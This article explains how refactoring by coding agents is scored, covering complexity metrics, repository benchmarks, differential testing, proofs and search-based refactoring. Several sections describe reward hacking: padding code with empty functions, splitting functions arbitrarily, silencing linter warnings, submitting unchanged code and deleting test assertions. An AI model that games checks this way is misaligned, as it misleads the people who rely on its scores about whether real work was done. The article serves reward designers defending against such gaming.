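# Rewarding code refactoring when tests can check behavior but not design quality

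## What a refactoring task is and how it is rewarded

Refactoring means changing the internal structure of code while keeping its observable behavior the same. Examples include splitting a four-hundred-line function (a named block of code that other code can call) into smaller ones, or moving a calculation repeated in six files into one place. Programmers refactor routinely. Golubev, Kurbatova and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,183 users of JetBrains programming tools for *One Thousand and One Stories*. Of those who answered the question about how often they refactored, 40.6% had done so almost every day in the past month, and another 36.9% had done so every week.

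Coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit them and run commands on their own, now refactor code too. The people who build and train them need a way to score the result. Tests can largely confirm that the program still does what it did before, but there is no agreed way to check whether the code is better organized. Benchmarks and training runs therefore use a quality proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a complexity score or a count of style warnings.

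### Preserving behavior and improving design

*Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks* (Opdyke, 1992), a doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, gives an early and careful account of what "the same behavior" means. The program must produce the same outputs for the same inputs before and after the change. Opdyke gave each refactoring a set of preconditions that guarantee this. For instance, renaming a function is safe only if the new name does not already mean something else in that part of the program. A tool can check most of these preconditions, but Opdyke noted that a few are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program.

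That account doesn't require the change to improve the code. In *Definition Of Refactoring*, the programmer Martin Fowler (2004) says the change should also make the software easier to understand and modify. He reserves the term for a specific discipline of small steps, each of which leaves the system working, rather than using it for any cleanup of code.

Refactoring is hard to score because a change can preserve behavior without improving the design. Opdyke warned that applying behavior-preserving refactorings arbitrarily is more likely to corrupt a design than improve it. A refactoring improves the design if the resulting pieces correspond to "meaningful abstractions" that make the program easier to extend, and which abstractions are meaningful depends on the application and the designer. Opdyke therefore concluded that refactoring could not be completely automated. Language models weaken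 that conclusion, since they can infer a good deal about a designer's intentions from names, comments and documentation. But his reasoning still applies to scoring, because two ways of dividing the same program can both preserve behavior, and the program text alone may not show which is better.

The value of a refactoring depends on changes that nobody has requested yet, but a reward normally has to be computed within minutes of the edit. Ward Cunningham compared shipping first-time code to going into debt in a 1992 report cited in *Managing Technical Debt*, and people now use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that poor structure causes later. *Technical Debt* (Fowler, 2019) gives an example in which a new feature takes four days to add to a clearly divided program and six to add to a muddled one, so the interest on the debt is two days. Cleaning up the muddle takes five days.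 With the cleanup, one feature takes nine days instead of six, but three similar features take 17 days instead of 18. The interest also arises only when somebody has to change the code, so a muddled module that nobody touches can be left as it is.

The usual name for the thing at stake is maintainability: how easily and safely people or agents can change the code later. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010, in the 2023 text that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) reproduces, defines it as the capability of a product to be modified "by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency". Under it the standard lists five narrower qualities:

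- modularity: a change to one component has limited effects on others
- reusability: parts can serve in more than one system
- analysability: a maintainer can find what to change and foresee what the change will affect
- modifiability: changes do not introduce defects or lower quality
- testability: someone can design and run an objective test of whether the product meets a requirement

None of these definitions contains a formula. Under the standard, the word can also mean either an inherent property of the product or the experience of the people who maintain it. Nearly every fast quality proxy uses the first meaning, because a program can compute a property of the code in a second but cannot compute anyone's experience.

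### The task and the reward

In a typical refactoring task, the agent receives a repository (a project's source files, often with their history), an instruction and a test suite. The instruction can be as exact as "move the validation code in this function into its own method" or as open as "reduce the duplication in the billing module". The agent may be able to run all the tests, or the graders may hold some back. The agent explores the code, edits it, perhaps runs the tests a few times, and returns the changed files.

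If the task is part of training, the score also determines how the model changes. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the same task several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ, and a program gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. A widely used version, group relative policy optimization, treats the attempts at one task as a group. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so only differences within the group affect training. If eight attempts at a task all score 0.5, the model learns nothing from them, and if a good refactoring ties with a bad one, training encourages both equally.

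For refactoring the reward usually has two parts. Call the behavior check B, say the fraction of tests that pass, and call the quality proxy Q, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A designer can combine them as a gate, where quality counts only if the tests pass:

R = Q if every test passes, otherwise R = 0

or as a weighted sum, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

R = w·B + (1 − w)·Q

The weighted sum lets an agent trade behavior for quality, at a rate the designer may not have intended. With 200 tests and w = 0.5, breaking one test lowers B by 0.005 and the reward by 0.0025, so an edit that breaks only that test and raises Q by more than 0.005 increases the reward. Deleting an awkward special case can have this effect, because it makes the code shorter and simpler while failing only one test. Under a gate, the same edit scores zero.

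Gates also have drawbacks. An excellent restructuring that fails a single test scores the same as a worthless one, and on hard tasks where every attempt fails some test, all the rewards are zero and training stalls. A no-op submission, which returns the code unchanged, still passes the gate, so designers often measure Q as an improvement over the original.

A gate can block only the errors its tests detect. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of model-written code. Many of them use a static analyzer, a tool that inspects code without running it, and feed its warnings back to the model for another try. These loops kept the code correct mainly where a gate, of tests or something similar, blocked broken versions. Kadam then re-ran ten techniques. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems with extensive hidden tests, an analyzer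 loop lowered the share of correct solutions by up to 9.94 points even though it had a gate, because the gate used public tests that missed errors the hidden tests caught. Some of that loss may be specific to HumanEval+, where the strongest models already score near the maximum, since Kadam found no comparable drop on contest problems newer than the models' training data.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. An agent can do this by breaking behavior, which a sound gate prevents, or by raising Q without improving the design, which the gate does not prevent. The second problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. For example, short functions may accompany good design in ordinary code because careful programmers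 tend to produce both. An agent rewarded for short functions can produce them without that care, and then the correlation that justified the measure disappears.

There is already evidence of this for code quality. Kadam's review includes studies in which fixes satisfied the analyzer but not human reviewers, and in which models learned through reinforcement learning to emit trivial code. Kadam's own experiments compared the analyzer loop and fine-tuning with best-of-n sampling, which draws several candidate programs and keeps the one a ranker scores highest. The loop and fine-tuning clearly beat it only on the issue counts that their own analyzers compute. A model judge (a language model that grades code) rated the loop's code lower for every model. Model judges have biases, such as favoring longer answers, so the lower ratings do not prove that the code got worse, but they do suggest that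 the loop improved only the issue count it was optimizing.

### The standard measures

The oldest measure still in daily use is cyclomatic complexity. McCabe (1976) drew a program as a graph, with a node for each stretch of code that runs straight through and an edge for each possible jump between stretches. With e edges, n nodes and p separate routines,

v = e − n + 2p

For a single well-structured function, cyclomatic complexity is the number of decision points plus one, where a compound condition such as "if a and b" counts as two. McCabe objected that programmers controlled module size by counting lines or pages, even though fifty lines containing 25 if-statements in a row can have 33.5 million distinct paths, more than anyone will test. McCabe advised projects to keep each module at 10 or below, a limit he called "reasonable, but not magical", and exempted long case statements, which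 choose one of many independent options. The complexities of separate routines add up, so a program's total is its number of decisions plus its number of functions.

Halstead volume, from the computer scientist Maurice Halstead, counts symbols instead of branches. If N is the total number of operators and operands in a piece of code and η the number of distinct ones,

V = N · log₂ η

The statement "total = price * quantity" has two operators and three operands, all different, so its volume is V = 5 · log₂ 5, about 11.6. Volume increases with the length of the code and the number of distinct operators and operands.

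The maintainability index combines both measures with the number of lines of code, LOC:

MI = 171 − 5.2 · ln V − 0.23 · v − 16.2 · ln LOC

A higher index is supposed to mean more maintainable code. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) rescales the index to run from 0 to 100 and sets all negative values to zero, because code near zero was already clearly hard to maintain. The index's odd constants come from curve fitting. According to Shape of Code's *Halstead/McCabe* (2025), a blog analysis of the index, Oman and Hagemeister tried about 50 regression models in 1994, fitting them to engineers' subjective ratings of eight sets of programs totaling about 28,500 lines. The sample is tiny, and choosing one of 50 models raises the risk of overfitting.

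Cognitive complexity, designed by Campbell at the code-analysis company SonarSource, is a newer attempt to count what makes control flow hard to follow. Campbell's *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* compares two functions that both have cyclomatic complexity 4. One is a flat list of cases that turns numbers into words. The other sums prime numbers with a loop inside a loop, a condition inside that, and a jump back out. Under the rules in Campbell's *Cognitive Complexity* (2021), each loop, condition or other break in the top-to-bottom flow adds one, plus one more for every level of nesting around it. A whole list of cases adds only one, as does an unbroken run of "and"s. The function itself adds nothing, so splitting code into well-named functions doesn't raise the score. The list of cases scores 1 and the prime-number function 7. Campbell designed the rules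 expecting programmers to try to improve whatever number they saw, which is the behavior behind Goodhart's law.

The remaining two measures are simpler. Duplication is the share of lines that belong to a block occurring more than once:

D = duplicated lines / total lines

The amount of duplication measured depends heavily on how long a block must be to count and on whether copies that differ in a name or a constant still match. A linter is a static analyzer for style and quality issues, and a linter count is the number of rule violations it reports. Some teams weight violations by severity or divide the count by code length, although dividing by length means that harmless extra lines lower the score. Linters and related tools also report code smells, which are recognizable patterns, such as a very long method, that often signal a design problem.

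Several of these measures are close to being one measure. McCabe could truthfully write that adding plain statements leaves cyclomatic complexity unchanged, but in real programs longer functions have more branches. Shape of Code took 730,000 methods from 47 Java projects and replaced the Halstead and McCabe terms of the maintainability index with estimates from line counts alone:

MI ≈ 155.91 − 22.6 · ln LOC − 0.1 · LOC^0.71

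The result was within 10% of the real index for 99.7% of the methods, and within 5% for 98.6%. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions in which complexity metrics similarly provided little information once the researchers controlled for size.

This problem is more serious when the index is used as a reward. By the approximation above, a 40-line function has an index of about 71 and a 10-line function about 103. Cutting the long function into four equal parts therefore raises the average index per function by 32 points, or a little less once the extra lines for headers and calls are included. The formula doesn't account for whether the cuts fall between sensible steps or in the middle of one.

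### One function, four submissions

Suppose a shop's software computes a price by applying three discount rules in sequence. Someone wrote the seasonal rule, then copied it twice and changed the constants:

```python
def final_price(price, quantity, member):
    # seasonal rule
    rate = 0.0
    if quantity >= 10:
        rate += 0.05
    if price >= 100:
        rate += 0.04
    if member:
        rate += 0.02
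    if rate > 0.08:
        rate = 0.08
    price = price * (1 - rate)

    # loyalty rule, clearance rule: the same ten
    # lines twice more, with different constants

    return price
```

Each rule has four decisions, so the function has twelve, and its cyclomatic complexity is 13. Four agents are told to improve the function. The first returns it unchanged. The second makes a cosmetic edit, renaming the variables without changing how the code is divided. The other two make structural edits, which change how the code is divided or connected. The third agent moves each copy into its own helper function, so that the main function only calls three helpers. The fourth writes a single shared rule that takes the constants as an input, and calls it three times. All four submissions pass every test.

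| Submission | Complexity of each function | Highest | Total cyclomatic | Total cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Variables renamed | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Three separate helpers | 1, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 16 | 12 |
| One shared rule | 1, 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Many projects limit the highest complexity of any function, so this maximum is a natural first proxy for design quality. Here it drops from 13 to 5 both in the submission with three helpers and in the one with a shared rule. A reward based on the maximum therefore scores them equally, even though the helpers only move the duplication while the shared rule removes it.

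Total cyclomatic complexity separates them clearly, 16 against 6. A different function might also have twelve decisions but no two parts alike, because it checks an order, works out the shipping and prints an invoice. Splitting it into three helpers is a standard refactoring, but it raises the total from 13 to 16 because every new function adds one. A reward based on the total would encourage an agent to leave such functions long, and even to merge short ones.

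Total cognitive complexity avoids that penalty because adding a function does not itself raise the total. The total falls from 12 to 4 for the shared rule but stays at 12 for the useful split of the order function, so that split earns no reward.

The average per function may be the easiest measure to exploit, though it looks like a compromise. The shared rule lowers it to 3, but leaving the original function alone and adding ten empty functions lowers it further, to 2.1. Adding them is churn, meaning edits that make a change larger without making the code easier to work with.

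A duplication measure works for this function if the detector ignores constants. A detector that looks for long exact copies finds none even in the original, because the constants break up every match.

Most reviewers would probably prefer the shared rule, but that judgment also depends on a guess about how the code will change. If the shop decides that no discount may apply to gift cards, the shared rule needs one edit and the three helpers need three. If only the loyalty discount changes, for example to require a minimum length of membership, the change is easy to make in its own helper, while the shared rule needs an extra option that the other two discounts don't need. This thirty-line example illustrates Opdyke's point about meaningful abstractions, since the three discounts may be one idea with different numbers or three ideas that happened to look alike when someone copied the code.

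Such metrics agree with developers' opinions inconsistently. Even a metric that is rarely wrong can be exploited by an agent in training if the agent can easily reach a case where it is wrong. Splitting a function anywhere lowers the highest complexity, merging functions lowers the total, and a comment that switches off a warning can lower a linter count. Any team that uses one of these proxies as a reward or a benchmark score therefore needs to find the easiest edit that raises the score and check whether agents make it.

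## Repository benchmarks: what passing tests shows about behavior

In a repository, the behavior check is nearly always a test suite, but refactoring lacks the signal that makes test suites convenient for scoring other coding work.

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, consists of real issues from open-source projects. For each issue, at least one test fails before the agent starts and passes after a correct fix. If that test passes, the agent changed something and the change worked. In a refactoring task, every test passes at the start and has to keep passing, so a submission that changes nothing gets full marks.

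Adding tests does not help. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, make this point formally. Let T be any set of checks whose expected answers come from running the original repository R. Then

pass rate(R; T) = 1 for every T

and a submission containing no work already has the highest possible score. They call this problem "Blindness". A larger T makes it harder to break something unnoticed, but no harder to do nothing. A reward consisting only of such tests would even discourage real work, because restructuring code risks breaking a test and leaving it alone does not.

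### Ruling out the no-op

One remedy is to add hidden tests for something that exists only after the refactoring. Suppose the instruction for the discount function in the previous section had required a new function, `apply_discount`. A hidden test that calls it would fail on the original code, which restores the red-to-green signal. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that also grades submissions against a rubric, 64% of the refactoring tasks specify the interface that the new code must expose. But the task's author has then made the main design decision, so passing shows that the agent built the required interface, not that the interface was a good idea.

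Hidden tests also protect against tampering. An agent that can edit the tests can make a failing one pass by deleting an assertion. Some benchmarks ban such edits, but this is awkward for refactoring, since moving a function to another file may mean updating every test that imports it. Hong and colleagues instead keep their checks in a separate container that the agent never sees, and rebuild the program from the submitted source before running the checks.

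A grader can also check directly for the requested change. *RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026) does this for Java with RefactoringMiner, a program that compares two versions of the code and lists the refactorings between them. A submission must compile, pass its tests and pass this structural check, which rejects stubs that compile but refactor nothing. For Python, the paper uses tests that inspect the syntax tree, the parsed structure of the code. Such checks show more when they are more specific. RefactoringMiner also recognizes renames, so a check that accepted any refactoring would let a cosmetic edit through.

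The remaining problem is that some tests fail at random, so an agent can lose credit even when it broke nothing. To build *FRONTIERREFACTOR*, a benchmark in which agents try to make working code faster, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran each candidate task's tests five times and discarded 31 tasks whose outputs varied. Five runs reliably catch only the tests that fail often. A test that fails one time in twenty will pass all five runs 77% of the time, and under all-or-nothing scoring it will then cause one in twenty perfect submissions to score zero.

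### An audit, frozen checks and a search for counterexamples

The 20 tasks that Hong and colleagues set are bigger than ordinary refactorings. Each requires the agent to move a whole repository to a different technology stack, for example by rewriting a C library in Rust, while keeping its behavior identical. Scores on these tasks therefore don't measure skill at everyday refactoring. The scoring method is more widely useful because it checks separately whether the agent made the change and whether the program still works.

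The evaluation begins with a migration audit, in which a language model reads the old and new source code and answers five to ten questions about it, such as whether the build still compiles any C. The model answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. It must cite evidence for any failing verdict, and a submission that fails even one question scores zero.

Next come the frozen behavioral checks, 130,118 of them across the 20 tasks. Their expected outputs come from running the original program, and a single mismatch again means zero. Submissions that pass everything go to six coding agents, the verifiers, which each get both versions of the code and one hour to find a difference in behavior. A verifier can't just report a suspicion. It has to hand in a test that passes on the original and reliably fails on the submission. If s of the six verifiers find nothing, the score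 is

S = 0.4 + 0.6 · s/6

Eight models, in 26 configurations, attempted every task once. The 520 runs divided as follows before the verifiers started:

| | Passed every frozen check | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the audit | 88 | 252 |
| Failed the audit | 30 | 150 |

The frozen checks alone would have accepted 118 submissions, a quarter of which had failed the audit. Of the 88 that passed both, only 28 passed all six verifiers. Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting had the best results as of August 2026, with five of 20 submissions accepted and an average score of 47.0 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol came next, averaging 28.5.

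Five of the 30 submissions in the bottom left cell did substantial work. Their task was to rewrite cmark, a C program that converts Markdown text, in Rust. They passed every check and seven of the eight audit questions. They failed the remaining question because the Rust followed the C statement by statement, including its manual memory management, and so lacked the memory safety that was the reason for the rewrite. That is close to a judgment about design, which no test of behavior could have provided.

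But the audit is only as reliable as its model judge. Two software engineering researchers from outside the project reviewed 156 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and their verdicts matched the judge's on 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the judge's verdict was stricter. This agreement is encouraging, but most audit questions are narrow ones that a reader can settle by pointing to a file. It may not carry over to the harder question of whether code is well organized.

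The verifiers found differences that the people who wrote the checks had not anticipated. ChartMuseum, a web server that stores software packages, decides how to handle an upload by reading a header up to the first space or semicolon. One migrated version stopped only at a semicolon, so it sent a request with an extra space before the semicolon to the wrong handler. The median successful search took 17 minutes.

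Results also depended heavily on which model did the searching. The two verifiers that ran on Claude Opus 5 found counterexamples in 55.7% and 53.4% of submissions, while the other four found them in 21.6% to 26.1%. With those four alone, the benchmark would have accepted 46 submissions instead of 28. Acceptance therefore means that these particular agents found no counterexample in an hour, and scores from different panels are not comparable. A training run would also need up to six agent-hours of verification per attempt.

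Refactoring changes a program's internals on purpose, so verifiers need rules about which differences count. For cmark, Hong and colleagues list eleven kinds of evidence that a verifier may not use, including the internal layout of data structures and bugs that the original also has.

All-or-nothing scoring is severe here. Of the 520 runs, 18 scored zero because they failed exactly one frozen check. Four different models failed a web application task because the home page stayed at `/`, whereas the original moved to `/#/`. Hong and colleagues defend the zero because such a difference breaks existing links, which seems fair for a drop-in replacement. As a training reward, however, this scoring would often give a model nothing to learn from, since all 26 attempts scored zero on seven of the 20 tasks.

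### Unfinished refactorings

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 170 tasks in seven programming languages, selected from 29,782 developers' commits whose messages contained the word "refactor". The developers' own versions change 11.5 source files on average. Experts rewrote each task description to specify the intended refactoring, then removed tests that enforced implementation details or checked things the description did not require. An agent resolves a task if every remaining test passes.

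The best result at publication was 41.2%, by GPT-5.2 running in the OpenHands agent framework. The same model resolved only 21.8% with a more basic set of tools, so the score depends on the tools as well as the model. All six models in the comparison are older than those Hong and colleagues tested, and current agents would probably do better.

Failed attempts were mostly incomplete. Shi and colleagues examined two models closely and found that about 90% of their attempts changed ten files or fewer, while about 90% of the developers' changes involved up to around 20 files. Agents often edited the central files correctly but did not update call sites, configuration files or test fixtures. Unsuccessful runs also took more steps, and in some the agent repeatedly made an edit, saw tests fail and reverted it.

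A refactoring can correctly change fewer files if its design needs fewer changes, but in these cases the tests also failed. Tests are good at catching incomplete refactorings, because something will usually crash if half the callers of a function still use its old name. They are less useful for catching a complete but badly designed refactoring, because it does not crash.

### Correct refactorings that fail the check

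Tests can also reject good work. Shi and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench. Among the tasks that models had failed to solve, 35.5% had tests so narrow that they rejected correct solutions, and 18.8% had tests for behavior missing from the task description. Refactoring is prone to the first problem. In the discount example, a test might call the helper for the seasonal rule directly. An agent that merged the three helpers into one shared rule would then fail the test, even though every customer would still pay the same price.

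In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) measured an extreme form of this problem, using proofs instead of tests. Each program came with a specification and a proof that the program satisfies it, which the proof checker Lean had accepted. They refactored the programs automatically, used Lean to confirm that the old and new versions agree on every input, and then checked the old proof against the new code.

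After structural edits, such as moving a function's body into a helper, the human-written proofs still worked only 4.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% to 26.8% for proofs by three specialized models. Nearly all the human proofs began by expanding the function's definition, so they depended on its exact form. Changing one identifier fixed 51 of the 54 human proofs on which Mandiga and Li could try this. But a reward that required the old proofs to keep working would have penalized nearly all of these refactorings, even though all of them provably preserved behavior.

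### Behavior that the tests never exercise

A test suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought of. Differential testing runs the old and new versions of the code on the same inputs and compares the outputs. It can cover many more inputs because nobody has to write down the expected outputs. In differential fuzzing, a program also generates the inputs.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, had six models simplify or speed up small Python programs, and ran each result on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Depending on the model, between 19% and 35% of the refactorings changed the program's behavior. Of the 933 refactorings that changed behavior, 202 (about 22%) passed all the existing tests. One of the three datasets had seven times as many tests per problem as another, but its tests missed a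 similar share, perhaps because many of them exercised the same paths.

GPT-4o was among the stronger models in that experiment, so the rate of broken refactorings is out of date. The 22% depends more on the tests than on the models, although better models may make subtler mistakes that tests miss more often. Setting up the fuzzing took a lot of manual work, which *DIFUZZI* (2026) now automates in a public tool.

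An easier precaution is to confirm that the tests run the changed code. The dataset in *Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring* (2026) contains only refactorings that meet this condition. Tests can run a line without checking its result, but they cannot detect errors in a line they never run.

Callers outside the repository are harder to deal with, because they may rely on a library in ways that its own tests don't cover. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) defines behavior as preserved when the same client code, run unchanged against both versions, gets the same return values, printed output, exceptions and visible changes of state. In one of its examples, a refactored program reads the first element of an array before calling a newly extracted method, and crashes where the original printed "ok". The definition is sound, but a grader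 still has to write the client code, which means guessing what outside callers do.

The comparison usually leaves out speed. Wang and colleagues ran six agents three times on each of their 60 tasks, for 1,080 runs, and compared how often each task's submissions preserved behavior with how often they achieved a verified speedup. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings of tasks was 0.042, or practically none. Pooling two groups of tasks with opposite patterns may explain part of this, because it can hide a correlation within each group. Half the tasks were rewrites in another language, which broke behavior more often but succeeded overall in 43.1% of runs. The other half were edits in the original language, which preserved behavior in 86.5% of runs but succeeded overall in only 17.8%.

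The task was to make the code faster, but in 208 runs (19.3% of the total) the new code behaved correctly and ran slower than the original. Some of these slowdowns are probably noise, because Wang and colleagues count any speed ratio below 1 on the worst workload as slower, while a speedup has to clear a margin of typically about 7%. Others are too large to be noise. An ordinary test suite would have passed a TypeScript dictionary lookup that ran at less than half its old speed and a C++ image parser that took about thirty times as long.

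Wang and colleagues also propose a continuous score for use in training, and it shows how hard it is to exclude the no-op by formula. If r is the old running time divided by the new one on the worst workload, a submission that passes every behavioral check scores

0.5 + 0.5 · min(r, 2)

unless it is identical to the original, in which case it scores 0. The maximum is 1.5. If "identical" means that no file changed, then renaming one variable lifts the score from 0 to about 1.0, and the image parser that runs thirty times slower still gets about 0.52. The benchmark's official pass criterion is stricter and requires a measurable speedup, which neither of these submissions would meet.

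### What a proof adds

Formal equivalence checking aims to cover every input. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes a tool that moves a selected piece of Rust code into its own function and then tries to prove that nothing changed. It translates the old function f and the new function f′ into the language of Coq, a proof checker like Lean, and attempts to prove

for every input x, f(x) = f′(x)

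In a simple example, a program sets a variable to 0 and the extracted code should change it to 3. A faulty extraction passes the new function a copy of the variable, so the original stays at 0. The Rust compiler accepts this version, but the proof fails and the tool offers to undo the change.

The guarantee holds only for what the translation represents. The tool handles safe Rust without concurrency, and reports code it can't translate instead of approving it. It compares results but not running time, so a proof would not have ruled out the slow image parser.

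A reproducible counterexample from a differential test establishes that behavior changed. If the test finds none, that is evidence that behavior is the same, and its strength depends on how thorough the search was. A completed proof establishes that results are the same, but a failed attempt may only mean that the prover was too weak. The automatic prover that Mandiga and Li used certified 178 of 179 helper extractions but only 50 of 122 edits that swapped the two sides of an operation such as addition. Nearly all the swaps it could not certify were in recursive functions, where a proof often needs induction. A reward that required a proof would therefore steer an agent away from recursive code, regardless of how well that code was designed.

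For now, proofs are practical for small mechanical steps in languages with good tools, while larger changes require tests and searches for counterexamples. Both methods still need a separate check that the agent improved the code, because unchanged code is the easiest to prove equivalent to the original.

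## Search-based refactoring: optimizing design metrics directly

Researchers tried refactoring code to optimize design metrics directly long before language models could write code. In search-based refactoring, a program edits code automatically, using only edits that should preserve behavior, and keeps those that raise a score computed from design metrics. O'Keeffe and Ó Cinnéide introduced the approach in 2003, and Mohan and Greer review fifty papers on it in *A survey of search-based refactoring for software maintenance*. The metrics are the search's only measure of good design, so these experiments show what rewarding those metrics produces.

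### The search loop

Code-Imp (Hemati Moghadam and Ó Cinnéide, 2011) is one of the main tools. It works on Java, where programmers group data (fields) and the functions that use them (methods) into classes. A class can inherit fields and methods from a parent class. Code-Imp can perform 14 types of refactoring, such as moving a method or field up to the parent class or down to a child class, changing which other classes can access it, and adding or removing a level of inheritance. It can't split or merge methods, so it could not have repaired the discount function in the first section.

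In its simplest form, the search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a class, a type of refactoring and a place to apply it, all at random.
2. Check the refactoring's preconditions, and pick again if they fail.
3. Apply the refactoring and recompute the metrics.
4. Keep the edit if the fitness function, a score built from the metrics, has improved. Otherwise undo it.

This method is called hill climbing. It stops when no single edit raises the score, even if two edits together would. Simulated annealing reduces that problem by sometimes accepting a worse program early in the search. A genetic search keeps a population of refactoring sequences, splices pairs together, adds random changes and discards the lowest-scoring ones. On five medium-sized Java programs, hill climbing with restarts did best overall. Hemati Moghadam and Ó Cinnéide took this as a bad sign, because it suggested that the search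 was giving programs "a lick of paint" rather than exploring different designs.

Many of these projects took their fitness function from QMOOD, the Quality Model for Object-Oriented Design, which Bansiya and Davis published in 2002. QMOOD starts from 11 metrics, such as the number of classes and the number of public methods per class. Each metric stands for a design property, and weighted sums of the properties give six quality attributes: reusability, flexibility, understandability, functionality, extendibility and effectiveness. For example,

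reusability = 0.5 · design size + 0.5 · messaging + 0.25 · cohesion − 0.25 · coupling

where design size is the number of classes, messaging is the number of public methods per class, cohesion is how closely the contents of a class belong together, and coupling is how much classes depend on each other.

Code-Imp's developers used three of the attributes as fitness functions. The understandability score rose significantly, and the flexibility score barely changed. The search for reusability, a very simple optimizer, illustrated Goodhart's law by filling the programs with empty classes, probably because every new class increases design size even if it contains nothing. Bansiya and Davis had compared QMOOD's ratings with expert opinion on commercial systems, but the programmers of those systems had no reason to pad them with empty classes.

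### Measuring the cohesion of a small class

The largest experiments concern cohesion. A standard measure is LCOM, short for "lack of cohesion of methods". In its revised form, for a class with m methods whose fields are each used by u methods on average,

LCOM = (m − u) / (m − 1)

The result is 0 if every method uses every field, and 1 if each field is used by only one method, so lower is better. Take a class for invoices:

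```java
class Invoice extends Document {
    List<Item> items;
    Locale locale;

    double subtotal() { ... }   // uses items
    double tax()      { ... }   // uses items
    String summary()  { ... }   // uses items and locale
    String heading()  { ... }   // uses locale
}
```

Three methods use `items` and two use `locale`, so u = 2.5 and LCOM = (4 − 2.5) / (4 − 1) = 0.5.

Now suppose that a search moves `locale` up to the parent class, `Document`. `Invoice` inherits the field and works as before, but the field no longer counts as its own. The only field left is `items`, so u = 3 and LCOM falls to 0.33, an improvement. Four other published cohesion metrics give mixed results for the same edit:

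| Metric | What it computes | Before | After | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCOM | the formula above (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.33 | better |
| LSCC | share of the class's fields that a pair of methods both use, averaged over pairs | 0.33 | 0.50 | better |
| CC | fields both methods use, divided by fields either uses, averaged over pairs | 0.42 | 0.50 | better |
| TCC | share of method pairs with at least one field in common | 0.67 | 0.50 | worse |
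| SCOM | similar to CC, but with more weight on pairs that use more of the class's fields | 0.58 | 0.50 | worse |

TCC falls because `summary` and `heading` no longer share a field within the class. LSCC rises because the class has only one field left and three of the four methods use it. The edit makes sense if receipts and quotes also need a locale but is a mistake if only invoices do, and none of the five formulas takes that into account.

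### How often the metrics conflicted

Ó Cinnéide, Tratt and colleagues (2012) compared these five metrics in *Experimental Assessment of Software Metrics Using Automated Refactoring* by running Code-Imp on eight open-source Java programs with about 300,000 lines in total. They accepted any refactoring that improved at least one metric, and each run lasted five days or until it passed 1,000 refactorings. The runs produced 3,453 refactorings, but the number varied widely between programs. There were 1,007 in JHotDraw, a graphics framework in which 86% of classes inherit from another class in the program, and 13 in JRDF, where only 6% do.

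Five metrics form ten pairs, so there were 34,530 comparisons. In 45% of them, both metrics improved, both worsened or neither changed. In 17%, one changed and the other did not. In the remaining 38%, one improved while the other worsened.

The acceptance rule raises the conflict rate because it excludes refactorings that make all the metrics worse. Most random refactorings do this, and they would have counted as agreement. But the rule also makes the 38% relevant to rewards, because the figure covers edits that a reward based on at least one of the metrics would have favored.

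Most of the conflict was between certain pairs of metrics. LSCC, TCC and SCOM tended to rise and fall together, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.70. CC and LCOM had a correlation of 0.72, but a high LCOM means low cohesion, so when one metric indicated an improvement in cohesion, the other usually indicated a decline.

*An experimental search-based approach to cohesion metric evaluation* (Ó Cinnéide, Hemati Moghadam and colleagues, 2016) extends the study to ten programs, 330,000 lines and more than 78,000 refactorings. It repeats the 45/17/38 split for the original eight programs and adds searches designed to make pairs of metrics agree or disagree. For most metrics, edits that improved both members of a pair were easier to find than edits that improved only one. SCOM was the exception. When an edit in the disagreement searches improved SCOM but not the other metric, the other metric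 got worse 81% of the time.

Some of the disagreement between metrics was superficial, but this depended on the program. In JHotDraw, refactoring could completely close the gap between the LSCC and CC scores without changing the program's behavior. In JRDF, the gap between the same two metrics barely changed.

The metrics conflict because they define cohesion differently. SCOM scores a class higher when fields are in the same class as the methods that use them, while CC often rises when fields move to the parent class. TCC counts two methods as fully connected if they share one field, so sharing a second doesn't raise the score. CC also ignores indirect use, so it gives extremely low scores to classes whose methods read fields only through small accessor methods, a common practice meant to make code easier to change.

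A metric can even conflict with a variant of itself. The inventors of these metrics treated counting inherited fields and methods as optional. In the invoice example, counting them would leave the class's scores unchanged after the move, because the class inherits `locale`. Ó Cinnéide and colleagues used LSCC to drive a search on JHotDraw and also recorded its variant that counts inherited members. The two had a correlation of −0.87, so edits that improved one usually worsened the other.

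The 2012 paper concludes that no single, unifying cohesion metric is possible. That goes too far, because the conflict among the five metrics proves only that they can't all be right. It doesn't show which are wrong or rule out a better one. Still, a reward designer who chooses one of these metrics is choosing a theory of cohesion, and an agent trained on it will make edits that are harmful according to the other theories.

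### The metrics that are easiest to raise

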